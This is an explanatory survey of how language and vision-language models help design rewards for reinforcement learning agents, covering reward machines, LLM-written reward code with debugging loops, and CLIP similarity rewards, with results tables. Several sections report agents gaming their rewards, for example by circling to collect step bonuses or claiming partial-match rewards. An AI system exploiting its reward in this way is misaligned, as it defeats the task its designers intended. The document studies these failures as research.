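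The agent cannot earn more by dropping the key and picking it up again, because in state $u_1$ that event no longer brings a reward. The policy receives the machine's current state as an additional input, since an image of the room may not show whether the agent already has the key.

Experts used to design reward machines by hand. *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to generate them from a task description and a picture of the environment. One model writes the machine, the code for the labelling function and a short instruction for each state, and another critiques them over several rounds. A person can also approve or correct the result.

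The policy receives the instruction for the current state as a list of numbers that represents the instruction's meaning. "Pick up a blue key" and "pick up a red key" have similar lists, so what the agent learns for one also helps with the other. In one demonstration, an agent trained on two tasks solved, without further training, a third that combined familiar steps in a new way.

ARM-FM adds the machine's rewards to the task reward, which was sparse in these experiments. On three difficult grid-world tasks with keys and doors, agents trained with ARM-FM earned almost the maximum reward, while agents trained with only the sparse reward, or with the sparse reward plus an exploration bonus, made no progress. In a Minecraft-like game, the ARM-FM agent learned to collect wood, stone and iron and then mine a diamond. On most of the Meta-World tasks, it succeeded more often than an agent trained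 with only the sparse reward.

Creus Castanyer and colleagues show that a well-designed reward machine does not change the best policy for the original task. This guarantee depends on the language model interpreting the task correctly. For example, a reward machine that required an unnecessary step would reward the agent for taking it.

### Recognising events in images

ARM-FM's labelling function is a weak point for non-experts because it reads quantities from inside the simulator that a camera doesn't directly provide. *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model instead. A language model writes the reward machine from the description, and the vision-language model checks each image for the relevant facts, such as whether the agent is holding the key or the drawer is open.

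The vision-language model makes mistakes, and a single one could move the machine to the wrong state for the rest of the episode. RM-VLM therefore keeps a probability for each state. Suppose the agent picks up the key on 5% of steps, and the model detects a key in the hand 90% of the time when there is one and 10% of the time when there isn't. After one detection, the probability that the agent has the key is

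$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.9}{0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.1} \approx 0.32$$

The reward is the change in the expected total so far, so the agent receives 0.32 instead of 1. Suppose also that an agent that has picked up the key is still holding it 95% of the time. If the model finds no key in the next image, the probability falls to about 0.08 and the agent loses 0.24. A false positive therefore gives the agent a small reward, most of which it then loses.

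A reward machine gives no guidance within a stage, for instance on the way to the key. Parac and colleagues therefore add potential-based shaping, using the vision-language model's estimate of how close the agent is to the next event. This sped up learning without changing the final performance. In a grid world, a robot task and a 3D game of collecting objects, RM-VLM had higher success rates than other methods that take rewards from vision-language models.

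RM-VLM calculates rewards without access to the simulator's internal quantities, so it is better suited to real cameras than the other systems here. However, the researchers needed correct labels for some of the recorded episodes to measure how often the vision-language model is wrong about each fact. Somebody would have to provide such labels for a new task.

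## Repairing generated reward code in sparse and dense tasks

Eureka improved GPT-4's reward code by training hundreds of agents per task. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026; not the RL-VLM-F team) tried a method that needs less compute and resembles ordinary debugging. An agent trains briefly with the generated code, a few simple checks test for known faults, and the language model revises the code using the results.

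They tested this on 13 tasks. Nine are in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds with walls, keys, doors and lava, where the task reward is sparse. In two more, a simulated arm reaches for a target. In the last two, a simulated body runs or hops, and the task reward is dense.

### The debugging loop

The researchers describe the environment in ordinary language and list the quantities the code may use, such as the agent's position and the object it is carrying. The generated function adds bonuses and penalties to the task reward. It can also record what has already happened in the episode, so that it pays for picking up the key only once. In the grid tasks, the loop runs as follows:

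1. A language model, in most experiments Anthropic's Haiku, writes a reward function.
2. An agent trains with it for 500 episodes, which the researchers call a probe.
3. If the agent succeeds in at least 95% of episodes, the loop stops. Otherwise, the checks below look for faults.
4. The model receives its old code, the success rate, the mean reward, the names of any faults detected and a fixed list of common mistakes. It then writes a new version.
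5. After at most three revisions, a new agent trains from scratch for 3,000 episodes.

| Warning | Condition |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Mean reward per episode above 0.5, but success rate below 20% |
| Shaping too weak | Mean reward below 0.1 and success rate below 10% |
| Learning plateau | After more than 1,000 episodes, success rate between 10% and 70% and rising by less than 5 points |

The third warning could never appear in a probe of 500 episodes. The first two warnings need a program that recognises success, so this method still depends on an expert's definition of the task, as Eureka does.

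Wang and colleagues found two recurring faults. The first, which they call reward flooding, occurs when small per-step bonuses add up to more than the reward for finishing. In DoorKey-8×8, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on an 8 by 8 grid. One generated function gave 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles, reaching the goal in only about 5% of episodes. MiniGrid gives at most 1 for reaching the goal, so 50 steps forward earned at least as much. Potential-based shaping would have prevented this, but the generated functions generally do not have that form.

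The second fault was misreading the environment's conventions. In MiniGrid, action 0 turns the agent left, action 1 turns it right and action 2 moves it forward, but some of the generated code treated these numbers as directions of movement. Other functions relied on quantities that the environment does not provide. A third fault, bonuses too small to affect training, was rarer and hard to distinguish from training that had gone badly for other reasons.

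In one DoorKey-8×8 run, the first version of the code gave the agent a reward of 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door and 0.01 for every step spent holding the key, so holding the key for 25 steps earned as much as opening the door. The agent succeeded in 29% of the probe's episodes. The first revision dropped the holding bonus and rewarded the agent for getting further to the right than before, which raised success to 67%. The second raised the one-off bonuses to 0.5 and added more reward for exploring, and success reached 78%. The last version dropped the exploration bonuses and penalised the agent for staying put for 60 steps. An agent trained with it finished at 99% success.

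### Results with sparse rewards

The table gives the success rate over the last 100 training episodes, averaged over ten runs. Each run had its own generated code.

| Task | Task reward alone | One attempt | Revised code | Hand-written shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-5×5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
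| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| ObstructedMaze | 0.5% | 7.4% | 6.6% | 6.5% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| MultiRoom-N6 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

On DoorKey-8×8, the single attempts had a mean of 58.3% and a standard deviation of 47 points. This spread is consistent with a mixture of near-perfect runs and near-total failures, and revision removed most of the failures. Hand-written shaping solved the task every time, so here the language model saved an expert some work but did not improve on the expert's shaping. A standard novelty bonus, which rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations, did not solve the task at any of the three weights tested.

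In KeyCorridor, where the agent must find a key in one room to enter another, the revised code beat the hand-written shaping by 57 points, but this result replicated poorly in later runs. Wang and colleagues do not conclude that generated rewards are generally better than hand-written ones.

Shaping hurt performance on tasks that agents could already partly learn from the sparse reward. In LavaGap, where the agent crosses a strip of lava through a gap, and in FourRooms, both kinds of generated code did worse than no shaping, though results varied so much between runs that the smaller differences may be due to chance. Even the hand-written shaping did worse than no shaping in FourRooms. The PixL2R experiments left out tasks that agents could already partly learn. On the two hardest tasks, every method stayed below 1%. The large gains came on tasks that the agent almost never solved by chance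 but that involve a few recognisable steps, such as getting a key and opening a door.

The revised code also benefited from up to 1,500 probe episodes, so Wang and colleagues gave the other methods the same total of 4,500 episodes. This made little difference on DoorKey-8×8, where the results were 4.7% without shaping and 57.9% with one attempt. But on KeyCorridor, the extra training raised the single attempts from 31.2% to 54.8%, closing over 40% of their gap to the revised code.

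Generated code helped a little on the two reaching tasks. In Reacher, success rose from 65.0% to 77.0% with one attempt and to 73.7% with revision. In FetchReach, success rose from 6.5% to 12.8% with revision. This increase is statistically significant, but the task is still far from solved.

### How much the revisions contributed

Retrying alone does not account for the improvement in the model's code. In one control, the researchers gave the model only the success rate and mean reward, said the results were suboptimal and asked for a better function. Agents then reached 68.6% on DoorKey-8×8 and 11.5% on KeyCorridor.

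A second control kept the fixed list of common mistakes but left out the warnings about the current code. Agents reached 87.6% and 70.7%, compared with 97.6% and 86.7% for the full method, so the general list explains much of the improvement. On DoorKey-8×8, the remaining difference comes from one run out of ten, which reached only 1% without the warnings. The other nine averaged about 97%. The full method solved the task with the same seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training). The warnings may prevent occasional failures, or this result may be luck.

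If the list of mistakes matters most, the model could be given it from the start. The researchers therefore wrote a better first prompt that fully described the action codes and available quantities and gave general advice, such as awarding bonuses only once. Every function the models produced from this prompt passed an automatic check for invalid action codes and undocumented quantities. The following table compares the first version of the code with its revision for Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's larger Opus 5, and DeepSeek's V4 Pro.

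| Model | Task | First version | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% |
| Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Opus 5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% |
| Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% |

None of the six differences is significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With the expert's fuller documentation, Haiku's first versions did about 21 points better on each task than with the basic prompt, so the documentation may have helped as much as a round of debugging.

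Ten runs per comparison were too few to be conclusive, though. On KeyCorridor, revising Opus 5's code improved four runs and left six unchanged. The p-value is the probability that all four changes would be in the same direction if each were equally likely to be an improvement or a decline. That probability is 2 in 16, or 0.125, and multiplying by six to correct for the six comparisons gives 0.75. The result could not have been significant however large the four improvements were.

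KeyCorridor is also a poor task for measuring small effects. Repeat experiments using the full method with the basic prompt, with three to five runs each, averaged 71%, 55% and 53%, well below the original 86.7%. When the researchers removed the plateau warning, success in three runs fell from 71% to 18%, but that warning had never appeared, so the fall must be due to chance. Chance may also explain why success rose from 71% to 100% without the reward-hacking warning, which the researchers interpret as a sign of false alarms.

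### Choosing between candidates

As an alternative to repairing one function, Wang and colleagues had the model write three independent functions, tested each in a probe, and trained an agent fully with the best one, using the same total number of episodes. This reached 92.3% on DoorKey-8×8, 60.1% on KeyCorridor and 24.3% on UnlockPickup, where the revised code scored the same. None of the results differed significantly from those of revision.

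The DoorKey figure is about what simple probability predicts. If a generated function either works or fails, and works 58.3% of the time, the chance that at least one of three works is

$$1 - (1 - 0.583)^3 \approx 0.93$$

A probe then only has to tell a working function from a failing one, which is easy when the difference is so large.

Another control combined both ideas, similar to a small-scale Eureka. The model wrote two functions, the researchers picked the better one, and the model revised it twice using only the numerical results. This averaged 98.4% on DoorKey-8×8 and 61.7% on KeyCorridor, compared with 94.6% and 46.5% for the debugging loop with the same prompt, number of model calls and number of episodes. Again, neither difference was significant. Both methods have the practical advantage of being cheap, with the model calls for the whole comparison of three models costing an estimated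 $9.49.

To find out whether the code or the luck of training mattered more, the researchers trained agents with every combination of five generated functions and five seeds. They then estimated how much of the variance in the 25 results came from the choice of function:

$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{code}} = \frac{MS_{\text{code}} - MS_{\text{rest}}}{5}$$

$MS_{\text{code}}$ is five times the variance of the five functions' average results, and $MS_{\text{rest}}$ measures the variation left after accounting for the function and seed averages. Suppose three functions succeed in every episode with every seed and two always fail. Their averages are 100, 100, 100, 0 and 0, with a variance of 3,000, so $MS_{\text{code}}$ is 15,000. The function averages account for all the variation, so $MS_{\text{rest}}$ is zero and the estimate is 3,000, which is all the variance.

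DoorKey-8×8 came close to this extreme. The choice of function accounted for 96% of the variance, with a 95% interval from 66% to 100%, and the seed accounted for none. On KeyCorridor the function's share was 50%, but the interval ran from 0% to 90%, so five functions were too few for a precise estimate. On Hopper, one of the dense tasks, the share was 7%, with an interval from 0% to 63%. If that estimate is right, better reward code can do little to improve Hopper's results.

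### Dense rewards and false alarms

HalfCheetah simulates a two-legged body that runs, and Hopper simulates a one-legged body that hops. The table shows average returns after 1,000 episodes, except in the last row.

| Reward | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 1,864 | 453 |
| Generated code, one attempt | 2,190 | 485 |
| Revised code, original checks | 2,040 | 525 |
| Revised code, adapted checks | 2,215 | 472 |
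| Hand-written shaping | 2,287 | 462 |
| Task reward alone, 1,600 episodes | – | 882 |

No reward produced a robust gain on either task. The HalfCheetah differences look fairly large, but returns varied by several hundred points between runs, and comparing one attempt with the task reward alone gives a corrected p-value of 0.74.

On Hopper, longer training with the original reward helped far more than any change to the reward. The revision procedure also used 1,600 episodes in total, but it used 600 of them for probes and then discarded the agents. The comparison shows that those episodes were better used for training. The researchers did not train an agent with the revised reward for 1,600 episodes, so they did not establish that it was worse than the original.

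Some of the revisions were misguided. HalfCheetah and Hopper have no point at which the task is complete, so the program recorded a success rate of zero for every agent. The mean reward was around 2,000, far above the threshold of 0.5. Each probe therefore triggered the reward-hacking warning, and the model responded by deleting terms that had been helping the agent.

The researchers replaced this check with one that compares the two halves of a probe. It flags returns as declining if the second half's average is below 90% of the first half's, and as stagnant if the two averages differ by less than 5%. The false alarms stopped, but in six runs per task the results were still no better than with a single attempt, so wrong diagnoses were not the only obstacle.

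The comparison also made it hard for shaping to show an advantage. The researchers presumably calculated returns from the benchmark's own reward, in which case agents without shaping were trained directly on the evaluation metric. Extra reward terms could then help only by speeding up learning. The PixL2R experiments, by contrast, measured performance by completed tasks rather than by the dense reward.

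Other evidence suggests that automatic repair can work on tasks of this kind. In *MIRA*, Zhang, Xu and Sun (2025) also monitor training and have a language model edit the reward when they detect signs of trouble. They report better final performance and sample efficiency than strong baselines on benchmarks that use MuJoCo, the same physics simulator. Between edits, their system keeps adjusting the reward to agree with sparse outcomes, so the agent does not depend only on the language model's edits.

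### When a comparison of rewards can be trusted

A short probe tests a reward on an agent that can barely do anything yet. A reward given only for the last stage of a task may look useless in this test but become valuable once the agent reaches that stage. In *RHYVE*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined how the ranking of candidate rewards changes as the agent improves.

Their main task was FrankaCabinet, in which a simulated robot arm opens a cabinet drawer. They used three candidate rewards: a dense one to get learning started, one that stays close to the actual task, and an alternative for later training. At several points in training, they saved the agent, made a copy for each candidate and trained each copy a little longer with its own reward. They then scored all the copies by the same measure of success:

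$$J_t(h) = \text{Eval}\big(\text{Train}(z_t, h, L)\big)$$

Here $z_t$ is the saved agent, $h$ is the candidate reward and $L$ is the number of further training updates. Every copy starts from the same agent, so a lucky start cannot favour one reward over another. The researchers repeated each comparison and counted it as reliable if the same reward won at least 75% of the repeats and its lead was clearly above 0.01.

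At the first saved point, 500 updates into training, no comparison was reliable, whether the copies trained for 50 more updates or 400. At 1,000, comparisons with 200 or 400 further updates were reliable. At 1,500, those with 50, 100 or 400 were reliable, but one candidate won the 50- and 100-update tests and another won the 400-update test, so a repeatable result can still depend on the test's length. At 2,000, no comparison was reliable. An agent therefore needs some ability before it can be used to compare rewards, but more training did not steadily make the comparisons more reliable.

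Wu and colleagues then trained agents on the dense reward first and switched early in training to the reward closest to the task. Switching at 50 gave an average peak success score of 0.389 and a final score of 0.163 over eight runs. Agents trained only on the second reward scored 0.215 and 0.022. When these agents got extra training equal to the amount used for the comparisons, their peak rose to 0.339 but their final score was 0.019. Starting with the dense reward therefore seems to have helped agents keep what they learned more than it helped them reach a high peak.

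This evidence is weaker than it looks from the averages. The difference in peaks between the two approaches has a p-value of 0.305. In a separate set of eight runs, an immediate switch at 50 reached a peak of only 0.185, though its final score was 0.120. The switch also came long before the researchers could first compare the rewards reliably, so those comparisons cannot have justified its timing.

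Results were less consistent with rewards written by a language model. With one set of generated candidates, starting with a different reward raised the peak from 0.211 to 0.639. With another set, it raised the peak only from 0.145 to 0.207, and when the researchers picked a schedule from three trial runs, they chose not to switch. A program that changed rewards during training, based on which looked best at the time, did worse than the fixed switch.

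The method is practical only for a short list of candidates. On the drawer task, comparing three rewards took about 29 minutes and identified the best one every time, while comparing ten took about 98 minutes and identified the best one half the time. For balancing a ball, where the task reward was already dense, every schedule reached the maximum score, so switching could not improve it. In a cube-stacking task, almost no agent succeeded even briefly under any schedule, so the researchers had no basis for ranking the rewards.

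## Image-text similarity as a reward and the harm done by false positives

A vision-language model can judge a task from images, without the program-readable quantities that generated reward code needs. Some of these models can score how well any image fits any sentence, and in 2023 two groups used that score as a reward without training the model on the task. Most of their agents learned to do what the sentences described. A third group worked on longer tasks and found that agents given similarity rewards often learned more slowly than agents trained without language.

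### From an image and a sentence to a number

CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021, consists of two neural networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other turns a sentence into a list of the same length. Training on captioned images makes the two lists point in similar directions when the caption belongs to the image and in different directions when it doesn't. If $\mathbf{g}$ is the list for the task description and $\mathbf{x}$ is the list for the current image, the reward is their cosine similarity:

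$$R = \frac{\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{x}}{\|\mathbf{g}\|\,\|\mathbf{x}\|}$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two vectors, and the denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Real lists are long, but this example uses three numbers. Suppose "a humanoid robot kneeling" becomes (0.6, 0.8, 0). An image of the robot standing, (1, 0, 0), scores 0.6. An image of it on its knees, (0.8, 0.6, 0), scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. The agent receives this score at every step, so it gets the highest total reward by kneeling quickly and staying on its knees.

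The background also affects the score. If the same kneeling robot on an oddly coloured floor becomes (0.64, 0.48, 0.6), it scores only 0.77, so the floor costs it about half of what it gained by kneeling. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, reduce this problem with a second sentence that describes the scene without the goal, such as "a humanoid robot". Call its list $\mathbf{b}$. They move the image's list towards the nearest point on the line through $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{g}$, then measure how far it is from $\mathbf{g}$:

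$$R = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\|\alpha\,\text{proj}(\mathbf{x}) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{g}\big\|^2$$

All lists have length 1 here, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. The formula gives ordinary cosine similarity at $\alpha = 0$ and counts only the difference between the two sentences at $\alpha = 1$. With $\alpha = 1$ and (1, 0, 0) as the baseline, the two kneeling images score 0.96 and 0.95, so the floor hardly matters. But the line between the two sentences may also miss something relevant, and Rocamonde and colleagues found that intermediate values of $\alpha$ mostly worked better than 0 or 1.

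### Success with poses and short tasks

Rocamonde and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to adopt eight poses, describing each in one sentence and using no task reward. They used the first sentence they tried for each pose. The agent succeeded in every test episode at kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits. It succeeded in 64% of episodes at putting its hands on its hips, and never at crossing its arms or standing on one leg.

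One of the researchers judged the videos and counted an episode as a success if the agent held the pose for at least half of its 100 steps. The researchers tested only the saved agent with the highest CLIP reward from four training runs, so the perfect scores come from the best run, not a typical one.

The baseline sentence did not fix the three failed poses, and strong corrections made them worse. But for kneeling, it brought the reward closer to human labels, particularly with smaller CLIP models.

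Two other changes mattered more. With the simulator's original colours, the agent learned to kneel in 36% of episodes. More realistic colours raised this to 91%, and a better camera position raised it to 100%. Agents trained with the largest model always knelt, while those trained with any of three smaller models never did, in two runs per model. Agreement with human labels had improved smoothly from one model to the next, so it did not predict where this jump would occur.

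Rocamonde and colleagues also modified CartPole, a simulated task in which the agent balances a pole on a cart. An episode normally ends when the pole falls, so any positive reward at every step would teach the agent to keep the pole up, regardless of the task description. They removed this rule, and the agent still learned to balance the pole.

Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, turned the similarity into a yes-or-no reward. They compared the image with the agent's goal and with other goals in the same environment. If $c_l$ is the similarity to goal $l$, the model's confidence in that goal is

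$$p_l = \frac{e^{c_l/\tau}}{\sum_{l'} e^{c_{l'}/\tau}}$$

and the agent earns 1 if this exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise. For example, similarities of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20 with $\tau = 0.05$ give confidences of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With a threshold of 0.5, the agent would earn 1 if the first goal was its own. The episode then ends, so the agent can't collect the same mistaken reward twice, although one mistake pays as much as a real success.

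Baumli and colleagues tested this in a simulated house, where the agent had to find, lift or move objects, and on an emulated Android phone, where it had to open apps. The agents never received the task reward in training, but their score on it rose along with the reward from the model. A gap remained between the two because the model made mistakes. They saw no reward hacking, but limit this claim to their training budget. Larger models again gave more accurate rewards and better agents.

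The wording of the task description also affected the results. On the phone, "Screenshot of [app] on Android" worked better than "Open [app]", presumably because CLIP was trained on captions, which describe pictures and rarely give instructions. A non-expert would more naturally write "Open [app]".

### Partly matching behaviour in Montezuma's Revenge

Holding a pose suits a similarity reward unusually well, because the image that best matches the description shows the completed task. Instructions with several parts are harder. "Cut down the tree" names an action and an object, so an agent partly matches it by cutting something else or only walking up to the tree. In *A Reminder of its Brittleness*, Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2023) argue that a model trained to give smoothly varying scores will reward such behaviour.

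One study tested the effect of partial matches in three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, using instructions from game forums. To separate this effect from other faults, a program compared the agent's behaviour with correct solutions and gave rewards by fixed rules. The agent received these rewards in addition to a sparse task reward and a novelty bonus.

| Language reward | Area under learning curve | Runs that reached the goal |
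|---|---|---|
| None | 0.550 | 100% |
| Full matches only, in order | 0.608 | 100% |
| Partial matches at a reduced rate, in order | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| Partial matches, in any order | 0.051 | 16.7% |
| Trained reward model | 0.069 | 16.7% |

The gain from full matches was not significant, but all three losses were. When the reward ignored the order of the instructions, agents kept collecting the reward for the last one, "walk left to the door", without first fetching the key that opens it.

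Huang and colleagues also trained agents without the novelty bonus. These agents never reached the goal with the task reward alone. They always reached it when also rewarded for full matches, though the area under their learning curve was only 0.287. Language helped a great deal when nothing else encouraged exploration. LEARN's results in the same game also came from comparing agents without a novelty bonus, and Huang and colleagues attribute earlier successes to weak baselines.

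Even correct instructions can keep an agent from finding a shortcut. The forum advice for one room was to climb down a ladder, but agents with only the novelty bonus learned to jump straight to a rope. Omitting some steps from the instructions did no significant harm, but learning became slower and less predictable when they didn't mention actions at all.

In the easiest room, agents with the trained reward model learned faster than those with only the novelty bonus. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the harm from false positives may depend on the difficulty of the task, and that language rewards could still be worthwhile where exploration is dangerous.

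### Why a false positive may do more harm

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, by the same group, names the two kinds of error. A false positive rewards a trajectory that does not fulfil the instruction, and a false negative gives a reward near zero to one that does. The paper argues that false positives slow learning more.

The argument treats the language-derived reward as an estimate $h(s)$ of the best return the agent can still get from state $s$, whose true value is $V^*(s)$. A weight $\beta$ between 0 and 1 sets how little the agent relies on the estimate. The loss that comes from using it, compared with the best possible policy, is at most

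$$(1-\beta)\gamma\left(\mathbb{E}_{\text{best}}\sum_{t\ge1}(\beta\gamma)^{t-1}\big[V^*(s_t)-h(s_t)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}\sum_{t\ge1}\gamma^{t-1}\big[h(s_t)-\tilde V^*(s_t)\big]\right)$$

where $\tilde V^*$ is the best return under the combined reward. The first sum covers states on the best policy's route and grows when the estimate is too low. The second covers states that the agent itself visits and grows when the estimate is too high. An overrated state attracts the agent, which then visits it more often and makes the second sum larger. Underrated states don't have this effect. If the estimate is cautious enough, the second sum is never positive and drops out.

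"Cautious enough" is stricter than never too high, however. The estimate for a state must not exceed the immediate reward plus the discounted estimate for the best next state. Suppose the goal is two steps away, and the estimate is a correct 0.9 for the current state but a mistaken 0 for the next. Nothing is too high, yet the condition fails because 0.9 exceeds 0. The proof therefore covers an estimate that is consistently low but not one with scattered false negatives. It also limits how large the loss can be, which is not the same as showing how fast an agent learns. (An appendix reprints a more direct argument about learning speed, very close to the one in the 2023 paper, with a warning that a reviewer had found it problematic.)

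To test this directly, the researchers took a perfect reward and either removed some of the rewards for reaching subgoals or added a one-off reward of 0.1 at a percentage of the locations on the map. The added rewards did more harm. But the same percentage can mean many more false rewards than missing ones. On a map with 10 subgoals and 1,000 locations, 10% means one missing reward or 100 false ones.

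At worst, false negatives leave the agent with no language-derived reward. In the 2023 experiment, agents without a language-derived reward learned faster than agents whose reward had false positives. The later paper reports the same simulated results, so they count only once. This argument assumes the agent has another reward. The negotiation task of Kwon and colleagues had no task reward, so a judge that nearly always answered "no" left the agent with almost nothing to learn from.

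### Three environments and a proposed remedy

The main experiments in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* used Montezuma's Revenge with 97 instructions, a MiniGrid task of visiting objects in order, and Crafter, a 2D survival game similar to Minecraft. The researchers first trained CLIP on labelled examples from each game, about 300 for Montezuma's Revenge and 80,000 for each of the others.

The agent followed one instruction at a time and moved to the next when its rewards for the current one reached a limit. A false positive rewarded the wrong behaviour and, because it counted towards the limit, also brought the agent closer to skipping the instruction.

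The table shows results for a version of PixL2R that scores only the latest frame. This version adds the score itself to the task reward, whereas Goyal and colleagues' original adds the change in score. The figures combine success rates on all subtasks and are comparable only within a column.

| Added to the task reward | Montezuma's Revenge | MiniGrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
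| Novelty bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Similarity | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Similarity and novelty bonus | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| Yes-or-no similarity | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| Yes-or-no similarity, corrected for frequency | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| The same with novelty bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

In MiniGrid, adding image-text similarity to the novelty bonus cut the score by more than two thirds. In Montezuma's Revenge, it made almost no difference, although reward maps showed that agents earned some rewards by falling off cliffs.

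The poor result in Crafter is weaker evidence against similarity rewards. The instructions led step by step to a diamond but didn't cover emergencies such as a zombie attack, and the researchers found that they hindered the agent. On test examples from Crafter, 98% of the model's positive judgements were correct. The researchers take the poor result as a sign that the model fails on unfamiliar behaviour, but even a perfect reward for following these instructions might have done no better.

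Their remedy, BiMI (Binary Mutual Information), has two parts. The first pays a single reward when the similarity passes a threshold, which they set so as to recognise about 90% of correct examples. This limits false negatives directly, while the number of false positives still depends on how well the model separates right from wrong. The second part reduces rewards that come too often:

$$r = \max\big(\mathbb{1}[\text{similarity} \ge \hat q] - p(l),\ 0\big)$$

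Here $\hat q$ is the threshold and $p(l)$ is the share of recent steps on which the model classified instruction $l$ as fulfilled. If the model detects "climb the ladder" on 5% of steps, the reward is 0.95. If the model detects the instruction on 60% of steps, it is probably responding to something else, and the reward drops to 0.4.

In MiniGrid, the threshold accounted for most of the improvement. In Crafter, the frequency correction lowered the score because the agent has to repeat some actions, such as drinking, to survive. Comparing the last row with the novelty bonus alone is the fairest test of whether language contributed anything. By that test, the corrected reward helped substantially in Montezuma's Revenge, made little difference in MiniGrid and hurt performance in Crafter.

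### What similarity misses in a sentence

The researchers also checked whether similarity falls when an instruction no longer fits the trajectory. They took matching pairs of trajectories and instructions and changed one side, for example by negating the instruction or playing the trajectory backwards. They also joined two pairs, then swapped the order of the instructions or removed one of the trajectories. The altered pairs still scored high, even though the model's training had included similar pairs as examples of mismatches.

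A model that misses negation may reward an agent for doing what the user forbade. Given "turn off the machinery, then perform maintenance", a model may reward the agent for doing the two steps in the wrong order, or give full reward for completing only one. Two sentences that differ in a single word, such as "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill", can have similar embeddings although they describe different outcomes.

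Some of this follows from the input, because a model that is given only the latest frame cannot check which of two steps came first. The joined pairs tested the order of whole instructions, which is coarser than the order of words within a sentence.

The evidence on spatial relations is less direct. Rocamonde and colleagues' simulated robot failed to learn to cross its arms or put its hands on its hips. These poses differ from ordinary standing only in hand position, and the researchers suspect that CLIP could not detect such small differences. The robot also failed to learn to stand on one leg, but this proves little because it has round feet and may be physically unable to do so.

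### Why the results differ

The number of steps an agent must complete in order explains much of why these rewards succeed on some tasks and fail on others. The successes came with single poses and short household or phone tasks, while most of the failures came with long sequences. The same contrast appears within Huang and colleagues' work, where language sped up learning in the easiest room. In a long task, an agent has many more opportunities to collect a partial reward and stop there.

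Thresholds are a weaker explanation because Baumli and colleagues succeeded with one, but Rocamonde and colleagues succeeded without one. In the later experiments by Huang's group, a threshold more than doubled the score on MiniGrid but did not improve it on Montezuma's Revenge.

A task reward mainly changes what counts as success. Without one, an agent that kneels at all is a good result, but if the agent already has a task reward and a novelty bonus, adding a language reward has to make it do better than it would with those alone. Neither Rocamonde and colleagues nor Baumli and colleagues made that comparison, so their results do not contradict the unfavourable results.

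The models also differed in how well they could interpret the images. MiniGrid consists of simple coloured shapes that look nothing like captioned photographs, and unrealistic colours alone eliminated most of the humanoid's success at kneeling. Larger models would probably give fewer false positives. But in the 2023 experiment, a program gave the rewards for partial matches, so the harm they did was not caused by a poor vision-language model.

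### Vision-language scores as a potential

Adding a similarity score directly to the reward pays the agent again at every step it spends in an overrated state. Potential-based shaping pays only for changes in the score. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, apply it to a vision-language model's judgements. They don't use cosine similarity. Instead, as in RL-VLM-F, a smaller network learns a score $r(s)$ from the model's choices between images. The potential is

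$$\Phi(s) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the episode ends in } s \\ 0.9\,\sigma(r(s)) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1. The factor 0.9 keeps the potential below the task reward of 1, so reaching the goal always pays.

Suppose the network wrongly gives a state a potential of 0.8 when its neighbours have 0.2. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent gains 0.99 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.592 on entering, loses 0.008 for each step it stays, and loses 0.602 on leaving. If the score itself were the reward, the agent would gain 0.8 for each step it stayed and might never leave.

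Müller and Kudenko tested four tasks in Meta-World and three in Franka Kitchen, a simulated kitchen full of objects the robot has to ignore. The potential sped up learning compared with the sparse task reward in all seven, though only slightly in two. On the button-pressing task, it also beat the hand-written dense reward. When they instead added the learned score directly to the sparse reward, in an adaptation of RL-VLM-F, it interfered with learning on three of the five tasks in their main comparison.

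The judgements behind these results were poor. Müller and Kudenko used small models that run on a single graphics processor. The models' accuracy ranged from 48% to 75%, compared with 49.5% for always choosing the same side. In Meta-World, the model chose the second image at least 80% of the time.

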